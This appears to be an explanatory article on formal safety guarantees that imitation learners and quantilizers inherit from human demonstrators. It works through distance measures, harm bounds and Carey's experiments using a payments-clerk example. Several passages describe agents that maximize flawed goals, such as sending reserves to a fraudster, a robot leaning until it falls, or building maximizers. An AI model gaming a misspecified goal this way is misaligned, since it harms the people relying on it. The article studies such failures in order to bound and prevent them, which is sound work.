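# Formal safety guarantees an imitator inherits from its human demonstrator

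## What does it mean for an imitator to inherit a human's safety?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of someone else acting. Nobody tells the system what counts as success. It receives the situations a person faced and what the person did in each, learns to predict the next action, and then takes that action itself. Engineers have applied the method to driving, helicopter flight and robotics (Foster, Block and Misra, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, 2024). Language models are based on the same training procedure, with pieces of text as the actions.

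Imitating a person is appealing for safety because a faithful copy does what the person does, and most people never cause a catastrophe. A system that maximizes a score, by contrast, may find ways of scoring well that nobody wanted. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, an imitator that did so and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation, easy to distinguish from any real person.

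Whether an imitator is as safe as the human it copies depends largely on what counts as a poor imitation. An imitator can match a person in nearly everything, and so be excellent by most ordinary standards, yet still do something dreadful once in a thousand tasks. Researchers in this field try to prove theorems that specify how good the copy must be, in what sense of "good", and how much harm can remain. Where they succeed, the imitator inherits the human's safety, meaning that the limit on its harm follows from how the human behaves and how close the copy is to the original.

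### The clerk and the copy

For example, a payments clerk reads an invoice in each task, checks the supplier's details, may phone someone, and then pays or refuses. Once in a million tasks, the clerk makes a disastrous transfer, such as sending the company's entire reserve to a fraudster. The company records the clerk's work, trains a system on the records, and replaces the clerk with it. How often will the system make the disastrous transfer?

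A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The clerk has one, even without being able to write it down. For a certain kind of invoice, the clerk pays at once nine times in ten and otherwise phones the supplier. The situation, or *context*, is all the information available when the action is chosen, including earlier emails and the steps already taken in the task. The clerk is the *demonstrator*, and the system trained on the records is the *imitator*. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", which can be misleading. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can be any policy, including one that does the job badly.

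What happens depends on both the clerk's policy and how the world responds. The clerk sends a payment, the bank executes it, the supplier replies, and the clerk reads the reply. Together, the policy and the world determine the probability of every course the task could take from beginning to end. A *harm event* is any set of these courses that somebody counts as bad, which here means all the courses that contain the disastrous transfer. A *cost* can also capture how bad each course is, by assigning it a number of zero or more, such as the money lost. The expected cost is the average over all courses, weighted by their probabilities. A harm event can be written as a cost of 1 for every course in the set and 0 for every other course, and the expected cost is then the probability of harm.

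Comparing the clerk with the copy makes sense only if both act in the same environment. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) makes this an explicit condition called fairness, which requires that an action's effect not depend on whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. An office can easily violate this condition. If a supervisor checks the clerk's large transfers but not the system's, the system can copy the clerk perfectly and still cause more disasters, because the supervisor was preventing some of the clerk's.

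### The three parts of a guarantee

The guarantees have a common form. If the human rarely causes a harm event, and the imitator is close to the human in a stated sense, then the imitator rarely causes it either. Each guarantee needs a premise about the human (for example, that the clerk's disaster rate is at most one in a million), a premise about how close the imitator is to the human, and a rule for deriving a limit on the imitator's harm from those premises.

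The two premises and the rule rest on different kinds of support. The premise about the human concerns the clerk and the job, and machine learning cannot establish it. The premise about closeness depends on the data, the model and the training. The rule is proved mathematically, so if the proof is correct and the guarantee still falls short in practice, either a premise was false or the limit was too loose to be useful from the start.

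A short proof shows all three at work. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studies quantilizers, agents that rank a human's actions by some stated goal and draw at random from the top fraction $q$. Write $h(a)$ for the probability that the human takes action $a$, $m(a)$ for the probability that the machine takes it, and $c(a)$ for a hidden cost that the stated goal leaves out. The premise about the human is that the hidden cost of the human's own behaviour averages at most some number $k$. The premise about closeness is that the machine takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the human, so that $m(a) \le h(a)/q$. Then

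$$\sum_a m(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a h(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{k}{q}.$$

The first step uses closeness and the fact that costs are never negative. The second uses the premise about the human. The sign of the cost matters because, if the hidden effects could be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, an acceptable average could hide large harms offset by large benefits. Carey proves that in that case only an exact copy of the demonstrations keeps any guarantee.

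### Relative and absolute, multiplicative and additive

The first step of the proof alone gives a *relative* guarantee that the machine's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the human's, whatever the human's may be. *New paper* (2015) announced the original quantilizer work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. It states that an agent that draws from the top tenth of actions has at most ten times the expected cost of the distribution it draws from, and one that draws from the top hundredth has at most a hundred times.

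Stating a relative guarantee doesn't require measuring the human, which makes the guarantee easy to prove but also easy to misread. Ten times the payments clerk's disaster rate is one in 100,000 tasks, but ten times the rate of a clerk who blunders once in fifty tasks is one in five. An *absolute* guarantee puts a number on the harm itself, which requires the premise about the human.

Limits on the imitator's probability of harm also differ in how they allow for an imperfect copy. A *multiplicative* limit allows the human's probability of harm times some factor, while an *additive* limit allows the human's probability plus some fixed amount. For common harms, the two limits can be similar. If the human errs in 10% of tasks, a factor of 1.1 and an addition of 0.01 both permit errors in 11%. But for the clerk's disaster, the same factor permits 1.1 disasters per million tasks, while the same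 addition permits 10,001.

An additive limit also fails to bound the expected loss when losses have no maximum, because an extra 0.01 of probability can add up to 0.01 times the worst possible loss. Cohen and colleagues think that assuming bounded losses overlooks how people manage risk. They argue that humans keep most truly devastating events below even a 1% chance, so the events humans make rarest may cause the largest losses. An operator should therefore worry much less about a rise from 1% to 2% than about a rise from one in a billion to 1%. Their own theorem gives a different kind of limit. As the human's probability of an event goes to zero, so does the limit on the imitator's probability, though the proof guarantees only a very slow decline, at the rate of a power of a logarithm.

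### Five ways to measure closeness

*On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) collects ten measures of how close two probability distributions are, and the relations among them. The guarantees for imitators mostly use the five below. Let $h(x)$ and $m(x)$ now stand for the probabilities that the human and the machine give to an outcome $x$.

- The *likelihood ratio* of an outcome is $m(x)/h(x)$. Carey's premise about closeness is a ceiling on this ratio, applied to every action at once.
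- *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one event. It equals half the sum of $\lvert h(x)-m(x)\rvert$ over all outcomes.
- *KL divergence from human to imitator*, $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m)=\sum_x h(x)\ln\frac{h(x)}{m(x)}$, is an average log ratio, with the human's probabilities as weights.
- *KL divergence from imitator to human*, $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,h)=\sum_x m(x)\ln\frac{m(x)}{h(x)}$, swaps the roles, so that the imitator's own probabilities are the weights.
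- *Squared Hellinger distance* is $\sum_x\big(\sqrt{h(x)}-\sqrt{m(x)}\big)^2$.

Gibbs and Su warn that conventions vary. Some authors double the total variation distance, and others rescale the Hellinger distance. KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because its value depends on the order of the two distributions, it can be infinite, and two distributions that are both near a third in KL may be far from each other.

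Now reduce the clerk's task to two outcomes, disaster and no disaster. The table compares three pairs of clerk and imitator.

| Measure | Clerk 1 in a million, imitator 2 in a million | Clerk 1 in a million, imitator 1 in a thousand | Clerk never, imitator 1 in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the disaster | 2 | 1,000 | infinite |
| Total variation distance | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.001 |
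| KL(human‖imitator) | 0.0000003 | 0.00099 | 0.0010 |
| KL(imitator‖human) | 0.0000004 | 0.0059 | infinite |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0000002 | 0.00094 | 0.0010 |

In the middle column, the disaster is a thousand times as frequent for the imitator as for the human, yet three of the five measures stay near one thousandth. For KL divergence, the order matters. With the imitator first, the disaster contributes 0.001 × ln 1,000, or about 0.0069, and the other outcome subtracts about 0.0010. With the human first, the same thousandfold discrepancy is weighted by one in a million and contributes about −0.000007, so practically all of the divergence comes from the slight difference in how often nothing goes wrong. The table doesn't show how much harm each measure rules out in general, but it suggests that an imitator can be close to the human by one measure and far from the human by another.

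Unlike these small examples, real tasks have far more than two outcomes, and the imitator may differ from the clerk in how it words emails as well as in how often it causes disasters. Grouping outcomes together never increases the distance between two distributions. So if the imitator is close to the clerk over whole tasks, it is also close in the two-outcome case, but similar disaster rates alone do not show that the rest of its behaviour is similar.

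### What ordinary training brings close

The usual way to train an imitator is behaviour cloning: adjust the system until it gives high probability to the actions that the human actually took. For each recorded action $a$ the training loss is $-\ln m(a)$, given the context. Averaged over the human's choices in that context, this is

$$-\sum_a h(a)\ln m(a) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m)\;-\;\sum_a h(a)\ln h(a).$$

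The last term depends on the human alone, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence from human to imitator. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) gives the same identity, averaged over the states the expert visits. Other training methods aim to reduce other measures. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses total variation distance to derive DAgger, a method in which the expert labels situations the learner has reached.

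Behaviour cloning thus penalises an imitator heavily for nearly ruling out something the clerk does, but hardly at all for leaving a little probability on something the clerk would never do. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, where the divergence is 0.0010 in the direction that training reduces and infinite in the other. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar two-outcome pair in a proof, and notes that training can typically be expected to make only the divergence from human to imitator small. To keep rare disasters rare, the paper favours the opposite direction, with the acting policy first, because that direction heavily penalises an action that is common for the machine and very rare for the human.

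Ordinary training also shrinks the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole tasks, and Foster and colleagues use this to bound how much reward the imitator loses. Their guarantee assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner's set of candidate policies contains the demonstrator's true one (*realizability*). The imitator's expected reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $4R$ times the squared Hellinger distance, where $R$ is the range of the total reward. After training on $n$ recorded tasks with $N$ candidate policies, the shortfall is at most $8R\ln(2N/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

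Suppose the clerk follows fixed rules that lead to disaster on one invoice in a million. Score a task as 1 if no disaster occurs and 0 if one does, so that $R$ is 1 and the shortfall is the extra probability of disaster. With a million candidate policies, a million recorded tasks and 99% confidence, the upper limit on the system's disaster rate is the clerk's one per million plus about 153 per million. The system may well do far better, but the theorem does not guarantee it. To reduce the added risk to one disaster per million, the company would need records of about 153 million tasks.

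## How much harm can come from choosing among a human's better actions?

A perfect copy of the payments clerk is as safe as the clerk but no more useful. A company that wants better results could give the system a goal, such as earning discounts from suppliers, and let it choose whichever actions score highest. But a written goal rarely covers everything the company cares about. MIRI gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

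Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers*, a 2016 paper for AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop, proposes a compromise between copying a person and maximizing a goal. A quantilizer considers only actions the human might take and uses the goal to choose among them.

### How a quantilizer works

A quantilizer needs a *base policy* (here the clerk's), a stated goal that gives each action an expected score, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. It then follows four steps.

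1. List every action the human might take, with its probability.
2. Sort the list by expected score, best first.
3. Go down the list, adding up the human's probabilities, and stop when the total reaches $q$.
4. Discard everything below that point and draw at random from the rest, in proportion to the human's probabilities.

An action can be a single step or a whole plan for a task. In the table below, each action is a complete way of handling one kind of invoice. The goal is the discount promised, and $q$ is 0.01.

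| Action | Discount promised | Clerk's probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the reserve to a fraudster who offers a huge discount | £2,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Phone the supplier and negotiate | £400 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Email the supplier to ask for a discount | £50 | 0.05 | 0.5999 |
| Pay in full | £0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Refuse to pay | £0 | 0.045999 | 0 |

The two best-scoring actions become a hundred times as likely. The email straddles the cutoff, so it gets only the remaining probability. The clerk's usual response, paying in full, now has zero probability.

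The "top 1%" is the set of top-ranked actions that together make up 1% of the clerk's probability, however many actions that takes. Splitting a dangerous action into a thousand trivial variants doesn't make it more likely, because the variants share the original probability. The clerk's habits also limit what the quantilizer can gain. If the clerk always did the same thing, the top 1% would contain only that action, and the quantilizer would be an ordinary imitator.

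### Why the expected cost rises at most 1/q times

As before, $h(a)$ is the human's probability of action $a$ and $m(a)$ is the machine's. For every action above the cutoff, $m(a)=h(a)/q$. For every action below it, $m(a)=0$. Only the action at the cutoff, $t$, needs an argument. Let $H$ be the human's total probability for the actions above $t$. They use up $H/q$ of the machine's probability, which leaves

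$$m(t)=1-\frac{H}{q}=\frac{q-H}{q}\le\frac{h(t)}{q}.$$

The last step holds because the running total reaches $q$ at $t$, so $H+h(t)\ge q$. The machine is therefore at most $1/q$ times as likely as the human to take any given action. This bound is the closeness premise of the earlier proof, so for every non-negative cost, the machine's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the human's.

With $q=0.01$, the clerk's one-in-a-million chance of disaster becomes at most one in 10,000. The quantilizer in the table reaches that limit because the disaster is above the cutoff. In general, if a share $s$ of the clerk's expected cost comes from actions the quantilizer keeps, the quantilizer's expected cost is $s/q$ times the clerk's. If disasters are equally common among high-scoring and low-scoring actions, $s$ equals $q$, and the quantilizer is as dangerous as the clerk. If they occur only among actions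 it discards, it never causes one. It reaches the bound only when all the cost comes from actions above the cutoff. That can easily happen with a flawed goal, since a fraudster can promise a better discount than any honest supplier.

The proof assumes nothing about the goal, so even if an enemy of the company wrote the goal, the expected cost of one decision would be at most a hundred times the clerk's. Repeated decisions can multiply this factor. If a learned imitator replaces the clerk, the factor also applies to the imitator's errors.

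Indirect harm counts as well. Before Taylor's paper, a familiar proposal for limiting optimization was *satisficing*, or accepting any action that scores above some threshold. One objection is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, which would easily clear the threshold. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a related doubt, that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it modifies itself or builds new agents. Both points are compatible with the theorem. A quantilizer based on the clerk is at most $1/q$ times as likely as the clerk to set up a maximizer, which may be reassuring. The same limit offers little protection if the quantilizer is based on a programmer who builds optimizing software every week.

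### Why no other policy scores higher under the same limit

Taylor also proved that, among all policies whose expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's for *every* non-negative cost function, none has a higher expected score on the stated goal than the quantilizer.

To see why, suppose a rival policy takes some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the clerk. Define a cost that is 1 for this action and 0 for every other. The rival's expected cost is more than $1/q$ times the clerk's, so it breaks the limit. A policy that satisfies the limit for every cost must therefore keep every action's probability at or below $h(a)/q$. A quantilizer scores highest under these ceilings because it gives the best action as much probability as its ceiling allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

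The argument also explains why the agent chooses at random among the better actions. An agent that always took the same fairly good action would raise that action's probability to 1, however rarely the human took it, and all the hidden loss might come from that action. Carey points out that some ways of mixing imitation with optimization have this flaw. One such agent picks the action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the human. If the possible actions form a continuum, the human's probability of taking that exact action is zero, so the hidden loss has no limit.

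The phrase "for every non-negative cost" means that the designer knows nothing about where the harm lies. In 2023 Alex Altair asked on LessWrong, an online forum, why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution, where a flawed goal is most likely to mislead. A designer who knows nothing about where the harm lies gains nothing by doing this, because any band holding 1% of the clerk's probability has the same worst-case factor of 100, and a lower band scores worse. But a designer who knows that the goal becomes less reliable as scores rise can do better than a quantilizer, for example by removing the top millionth of the clerk's list, which eliminates the disaster.

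### Choosing the fraction

A smaller $q$ gives a higher expected score and a weaker limit on harm. If the clerk's hidden cost averages at most $k$, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus $k/q$. Suppose the reserve is £1 million and losing it is the only hidden cost. The clerk loses it once in a million invoices, so $k$ is £1 per invoice.

| $q$ | Chance of disaster | Average discount promised | Guaranteed performance |
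|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the clerk) | 1 in 1,000,000 | £4 | £3 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 50,000 | £78 | £58 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | £190 | £90 |
| 0.004 | 1 in 4,000 | £400 | £150 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | £402 | −£598 |
| 0.000001 | certain | £2,000 | −£998,000 |

At the top of the table, the quantilizer keeps so many mediocre actions that it loses most of the available gain. At the bottom, it keeps so few actions that the risk of disaster outweighs the gain. A good setting lies between the two in this example, but some goals have no good setting. If the only way to score well is to do something harmful, every setting that improves the score also makes the outcome worse, and the company needs a different goal.

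*Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the table, lowering the setting from 0.004 to 0.001 raises the average discount by £2 and lowers the guaranteed performance by about £750. A company that watched only the discounts would see a slight improvement. To choose the setting well, it needs an estimate of $k$, the average of a cost that nobody wrote into the goal. It can estimate $k$ from past results when losses are common, but its records may not include a one-in-a-million disaster. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it interacts with its environment.

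A different design accepts any action whose score is within, say, 10% of the best one available. It is less likely to allow mediocre actions, but it doesn't cap each action's probability, so it loses the bound on harm. In the clerk's invoice example, the only action that scores within 10% of £2,000 is sending the reserve to the fraudster, so this agent would do that every time.

Capping the goal works better. Suppose the company counts discounts only up to £400. The fraudster's offer now ties with an ordinary negotiation, so the risk depends on how the quantilizer handles ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a quantilizer that splits probability among actions tied at the cutoff in proportion to the base policy. With that rule, the chance of disaster never rises above about 1 in 4,000, however small $q$ becomes. Carey's definition allows any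 order among tied actions, so the fraudster could come first, in which case $q=0.001$ would again give one disaster in a thousand. Both definitions satisfy the $1/q$ bound.

Sharing ties in proportion also means that a cap protects most when the human often reaches it. If the clerk earned the full counted discount on half of all invoices, no choice of $q$ could more than double the disaster rate. The designer would need a goal that is easy to achieve safely, such as making a single paperclip with the steel and tools already available, and would have to judge correctly that a safe way to achieve it exists.

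### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

The analysis so far assumes that hidden effects are harmful or neutral, never beneficial. Carey argues that whether quantilizing is worthwhile depends largely on this assumption. In his framework, an action's true value is its stated score plus a hidden effect, which can be positive or negative. The demonstrations are adequate if the human's hidden effects average at least $-k$. The idea is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the stated goal must show it by example.

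Suppose no hidden effect can be better than $+b$. Carey extends Taylor's bound to show that the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus

$$\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

With $k=1$ and $q=0.01$, the loss can be as high as 100 if hidden effects are never positive, and as high as 1,090 if they can reach $+10$. The guarantee weakens because the quantilizer may keep the human's hidden harms and drop the benefits that offset them.

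The recommendation changes if hidden effects have a worst value, $-b$, but no best one. A maximizer is then guaranteed its top score minus $b$, and an imitator the human's average score minus $k$. Carey's proof shows that no policy can guarantee more than the larger of these two numbers. (The theorem as printed makes the stronger claim that no policy can exceed either number, which the maximizer's guarantee can contradict.) If the best available discount is £500 and the worst hidden loss is £200, the company should maximize, which guarantees £300. If the worst loss is £1 million, it should copy the clerk. Quantilizing never gives the best guarantee in this case.

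If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in either direction, the guarantee no longer holds after even a slight departure from exact imitation. Suppose the human takes each of two actions half the time, and one has a hidden effect of −£1 million and the other +£1 million. The human's average effect is zero. A machine that takes the harmful action 51% of the time loses £20,000 on average, and larger hidden effects can increase that loss without limit.

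Taylor recognised a version of this problem. According to MIRI, she showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Everyday choices might be like this if their distant consequences are large. The $1/q$ bound still holds if one counts only the harms, but the human's average harm is then already large, so a bound of a hundred times that average, when $q$ is 0.01, gives little assurance. Counting only harms therefore suits a narrow job, such as paying invoices, better than an open-ended one, such as running a country's economy.

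### Carey's tests

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but Carey built several for a paper at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. He used three simulated tasks, each with a stated goal that differs from the true measure of performance.

- In Mountain Car-RR, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the stated goal rewards it for being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 human attempts.
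- In Hopper-RR, a simulated robot should stay up and move forward, but the stated goal rewards a forward lean. The data contain 3,835 attempts.
- In Video Pinball-RR, the stated goal is the game score. The true measure subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. Carey used 380 recorded games.

For each task, he trained networks to copy only the human attempts that scored best on the stated goal. He compared these networks with one that copied all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the stated goal.

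In all three tasks, the maximizers scored well on the stated goal and badly on the true measure. The robot, for instance, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three. In Hopper-RR, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger $q$ did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's summary that quantilizing outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore correct for the maximizers but not for the imitators.

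Video Pinball-RR is the only one of the three tasks for which Carey's theory gives quantilizers a guarantee, since its hidden effect is never positive. Carey says errors may have arisen because the quantilizers learned from a sample of human play rather than the human's actual probabilities, and because the trained networks only approximated the policy in the theorem. A shortage of data may also have contributed, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. The theorem concerns the worst hidden harm that its premises allow, so a mediocre average score does not refute it. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare disasters, because Carey trained each kind of quantilizer only five times and measured its overall performance.

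### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few choices?

In 2021 a LessWrong user, itaibn0, objected to the whole idea in a post titled *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*. According to the post, a quantilizer with $q=2^{-n}$ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only $n$ bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. Each bit settles one yes-or-no choice, so $n$ bits can single out one of $2^n$ plans. For $q=0.01$, $n$ is less than seven.

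A quantilizer with $q$ near $2^{-n}$ performs about as well as an optimizer whose output is limited to $n$ bits. A plan that takes $n$ bits to describe turns up about once in every $2^n$ random plans, so the quantilizer does at least as well as the best such plan. Conversely, the optimizer can pick from a list of plans generated by a fixed pseudo-random procedure. About one in $2^n$ of these plans is in the top $2^{-n}$ fraction, so the optimizer can expect to find one early enough in the list to identify it with roughly $n$ bits. itaibn0 judged quantilizers a failure because AI safety researchers had already considered restricting a system's output and found it unsatisfactory.

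The main reply is that the argument assumes a base policy of random plans, and a quantilizer is only as safe and capable as its base policy. Almost all random motor commands fail to make a robot brew coffee, so a quantilizer built on them needs a very small $q$ to achieve anything. But if people steer the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer that chooses from the best quarter of their attempts succeeds every time. This takes only two bits of selection because the people supply nearly all the skill.

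Whether a limit on bits provides protection also depends on where the options come from. A perfect optimizer that chooses the best of 100 actions drawn independently from the clerk's policy (best-of-$n$ sampling) can cause the disaster only if a disastrous action is among them. The probability of that is at most 100 in a million, the same limit as for the quantilizer. There is no such limit for an optimizer that uses seven bits to choose among 128 arbitrary computer programs, because one of them may be catastrophic and score best.

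The objection is stronger as a point about usefulness. If people come up with a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer will seldom choose it unless $q$ is close to one in a billion. At that setting, the upper bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster is about 1,000, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

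## Which measures of closeness to the human limit harm?

A quantilizer by design keeps every action's likelihood ratio at or below $1/q$, but a learned imitator has no such bound. Training and learning theory limit other measures, such as the KL divergence from human to imitator, and an imitator can still do a lot of harm when one of these is small.

Let $p$ be the human's probability of causing the harm event and $m$ the imitator's. Grouping outcomes never increases any of these measures, so we can bound $m$ by comparing just two outcomes, harm and no harm. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) derives several classic inequalities from this reduction. The reduction doesn't loosen the worst-case bound on $m$, because an imitator can reach any value the two-outcome comparison allows by shifting probability from harmless outcomes to harmful ones while keeping the human's proportions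 within each group.

### From closeness to a probability of harm

Suppose the likelihood ratio $m(x)/h(x)$ is at most $c$ for every outcome $x$. Summing $m(x)\le c\,h(x)$ over the harmful outcomes gives $m\le cp$, so the imitator is at most $c$ times as likely as the human to cause harm. If the human has zero probability of causing a particular harm, so does the imitator.

If total variation distance is at most $d$, then $m\le p+d$, and a very careful human is hardly better than a fairly careful one.

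For squared Hellinger distance, the harmful outcome alone contributes $(\sqrt m-\sqrt p)^2$. If the whole distance is at most $d$, then

$$m\le(\sqrt p+\sqrt d)^2=p+2\sqrt{pd}+d\le 2p+2d.$$

This limit is partly multiplicative and partly additive, which helps when $d$ is much smaller than $p$. If a clerk causes one disaster per million tasks and the distance is one in 100 million, the limit is 1.21 disasters per million tasks. Converting the distance into total variation first would raise the limit to about 101 per million.

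*Chi-squared divergence* is the average squared departure of the likelihood ratio from 1, weighted by the human's probabilities:

$$\chi^2(m\,\|\,h)=\sum_x h(x)\Big(\frac{m(x)}{h(x)}-1\Big)^2.$$

Suppose there are two outcomes, harm and no harm, and the human causes harm with probability $p$ and the imitator with probability $m$. The chi-squared divergence of the imitator from the human is then $(m-p)^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, so limiting it to $d$ gives $m\le p+\sqrt{d\,p(1-p)}$. For small $p$ and fixed $d$, the maximum added risk is roughly proportional to the square root of the human's own risk.

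Now take KL divergence with the human first and a limit of $k$. If the human never causes the harm, the divergence is $-\ln(1-m)$, and so

$$m\le 1-e^{-k}.$$

At $k=0.01$, an imitator of a flawless clerk can cause a disaster in 1% of tasks. At $k=1$ it can do so in 63%. (The unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms is the *nat*.)

With the imitator first, any harm that is impossible for the human makes the divergence infinite, so a finite limit rules it out. For $p$ above zero, the limit is

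$$m\ln\frac{m}{p}+(1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-p}\le k,\qquad\text{which implies}\qquad m\le\frac{k+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

The bound on the imitator's disaster rate depends on the human's disaster probability only through its logarithm, so the bound can be loose even when that probability is tiny. If the clerk causes one disaster per million, the exact inequality allows an imitator with a KL divergence of 1 nat from the clerk a disaster rate of about 9.5%.

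The table gives the worst case for each measure, in disasters per million tasks.

| Measure and limit | Clerk never, $d=0.01$ | Clerk 1 per million, $d=0.01$ | Clerk 1 per million, $d=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most $1+d$ | 0 | 1.01 | 2 |
| Chi-squared(imitator‖human) at most $d$ | 0 | 101 | 1,001 |
| KL(imitator‖human) at most $d$ | 0 | 1,572 | 95,100 |
| KL(human‖imitator) at most $d$ | 9,950 | 9,960 | 632,000 |
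| Squared Hellinger distance at most $d$ | 9,975 | 10,175 | 751,000 |
| Total variation distance at most $d$ | 10,000 | 10,001 | 1,000,000 |

There is some reason to use the same $d$ for different measures, because some of the bounds imply others. A likelihood ratio of at most $1+d$ keeps chi-squared at or below $d$. Chi-squared in turn limits KL(imitator‖human), which is at most $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, an inequality listed in *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015). KL divergence in either direction limits squared Hellinger distance. The reverse implications don't hold in general. For example, two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and arbitrarily far apart in KL.

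*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, and so produces about one harmful output a day. If a human demonstrator has that same rate of harm, a limit of 1 nat on KL(imitator‖human) allows the imitator a rate of up to 9.5%, or 95,000 harmful outputs a day. Under this KL limit, a safer human helps surprisingly little. For a clerk with one disaster in a billion tasks, it still allows 5.9%, while a limit of 1 on chi-squared allows about one in 32,000.

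Papers often use Pinsker's inequality as a shortcut from KL to a limit on harm. Under this inequality, total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies it to language models trained on automatic checks that sometimes accept wrong answers. There it limits how far training can move the probability of an accepted wrong answer from its value under a reference model. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds harm by the reference model's harm plus $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is twice Pinsker's bound on total variation distance.

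For rare events, the shortcut gives a much looser limit than KL itself allows. At 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality adds 7 percentage points to the clerk's disaster rate, and the looser version adds 14. The true worst case is a disaster rate of 1% when the human comes first in the KL divergence and 0.16% when the imitator does. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that above 1.594 nats another standard inequality, which limits total variation to $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, is tighter than Pinsker's, but it is no better for rare events. Moya and colleagues also note that KL limits the size of a change but not its direction, so a small divergence from a harmful reference does not guarantee that harm will fall.

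It is hard to establish a limit on any of the three measures that keep rare harm rare when the imitator is learned. Each measure is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to something the human would never do, and language models ordinarily give every possible next token some probability. Checking the limit also requires the human's probabilities, which nobody knows.

A reference policy that is a model is easier to work with, because a computer can calculate its probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) caps the likelihood ratio between an optimized policy and a safe one. It enforces the cap by drawing candidate actions and rejecting some at random.

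### When losses have no maximum

If the only possible loss is the company's £1 million reserve, the disaster rates in the table are also expected losses in pounds per invoice. The measures differ even more in how well they limit harm when losses vary and have no maximum.

If the likelihood ratio of the imitator to the human never exceeds $c$, the imitator's expected harm is at most $c$ times the human's, even when harm has no upper limit. If the total-variation distance between them is at most $d$ and harm never exceeds $B$, the imitator's expected harm is at most $dB$ more than the human's. Without an upper limit on harm, a bound on total variation guarantees nothing about expected harm, and neither does any other additive bound. Bounds on squared Hellinger distance and KL(human‖imitator) also need harm to have an upper limit.

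Chi-squared divergence needs no ceiling. The difference between the two expected costs is the average, under the human, of $(m/h-1)$ times the cost's departure from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2(m\,\|\,h)}\;\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human's cost. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a close relative of this, in which the expected cost is at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the human's root-mean-square cost. Either version requires the human's cost to have a finite variance.

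For KL(imitator‖human), the corresponding inequality holds for every $t>0$:

$$\text{imitator's expected cost}\;\le\;\frac{1}{t}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,h)+\ln\sum_x h(x)\,e^{t\,c(x)}\Big).$$

The sum is finite for some $t$ only if the probability of large losses falls at least exponentially with their size. If it falls more slowly, the distribution is called *heavy-tailed*, and the right-hand side is infinite for every $t$.

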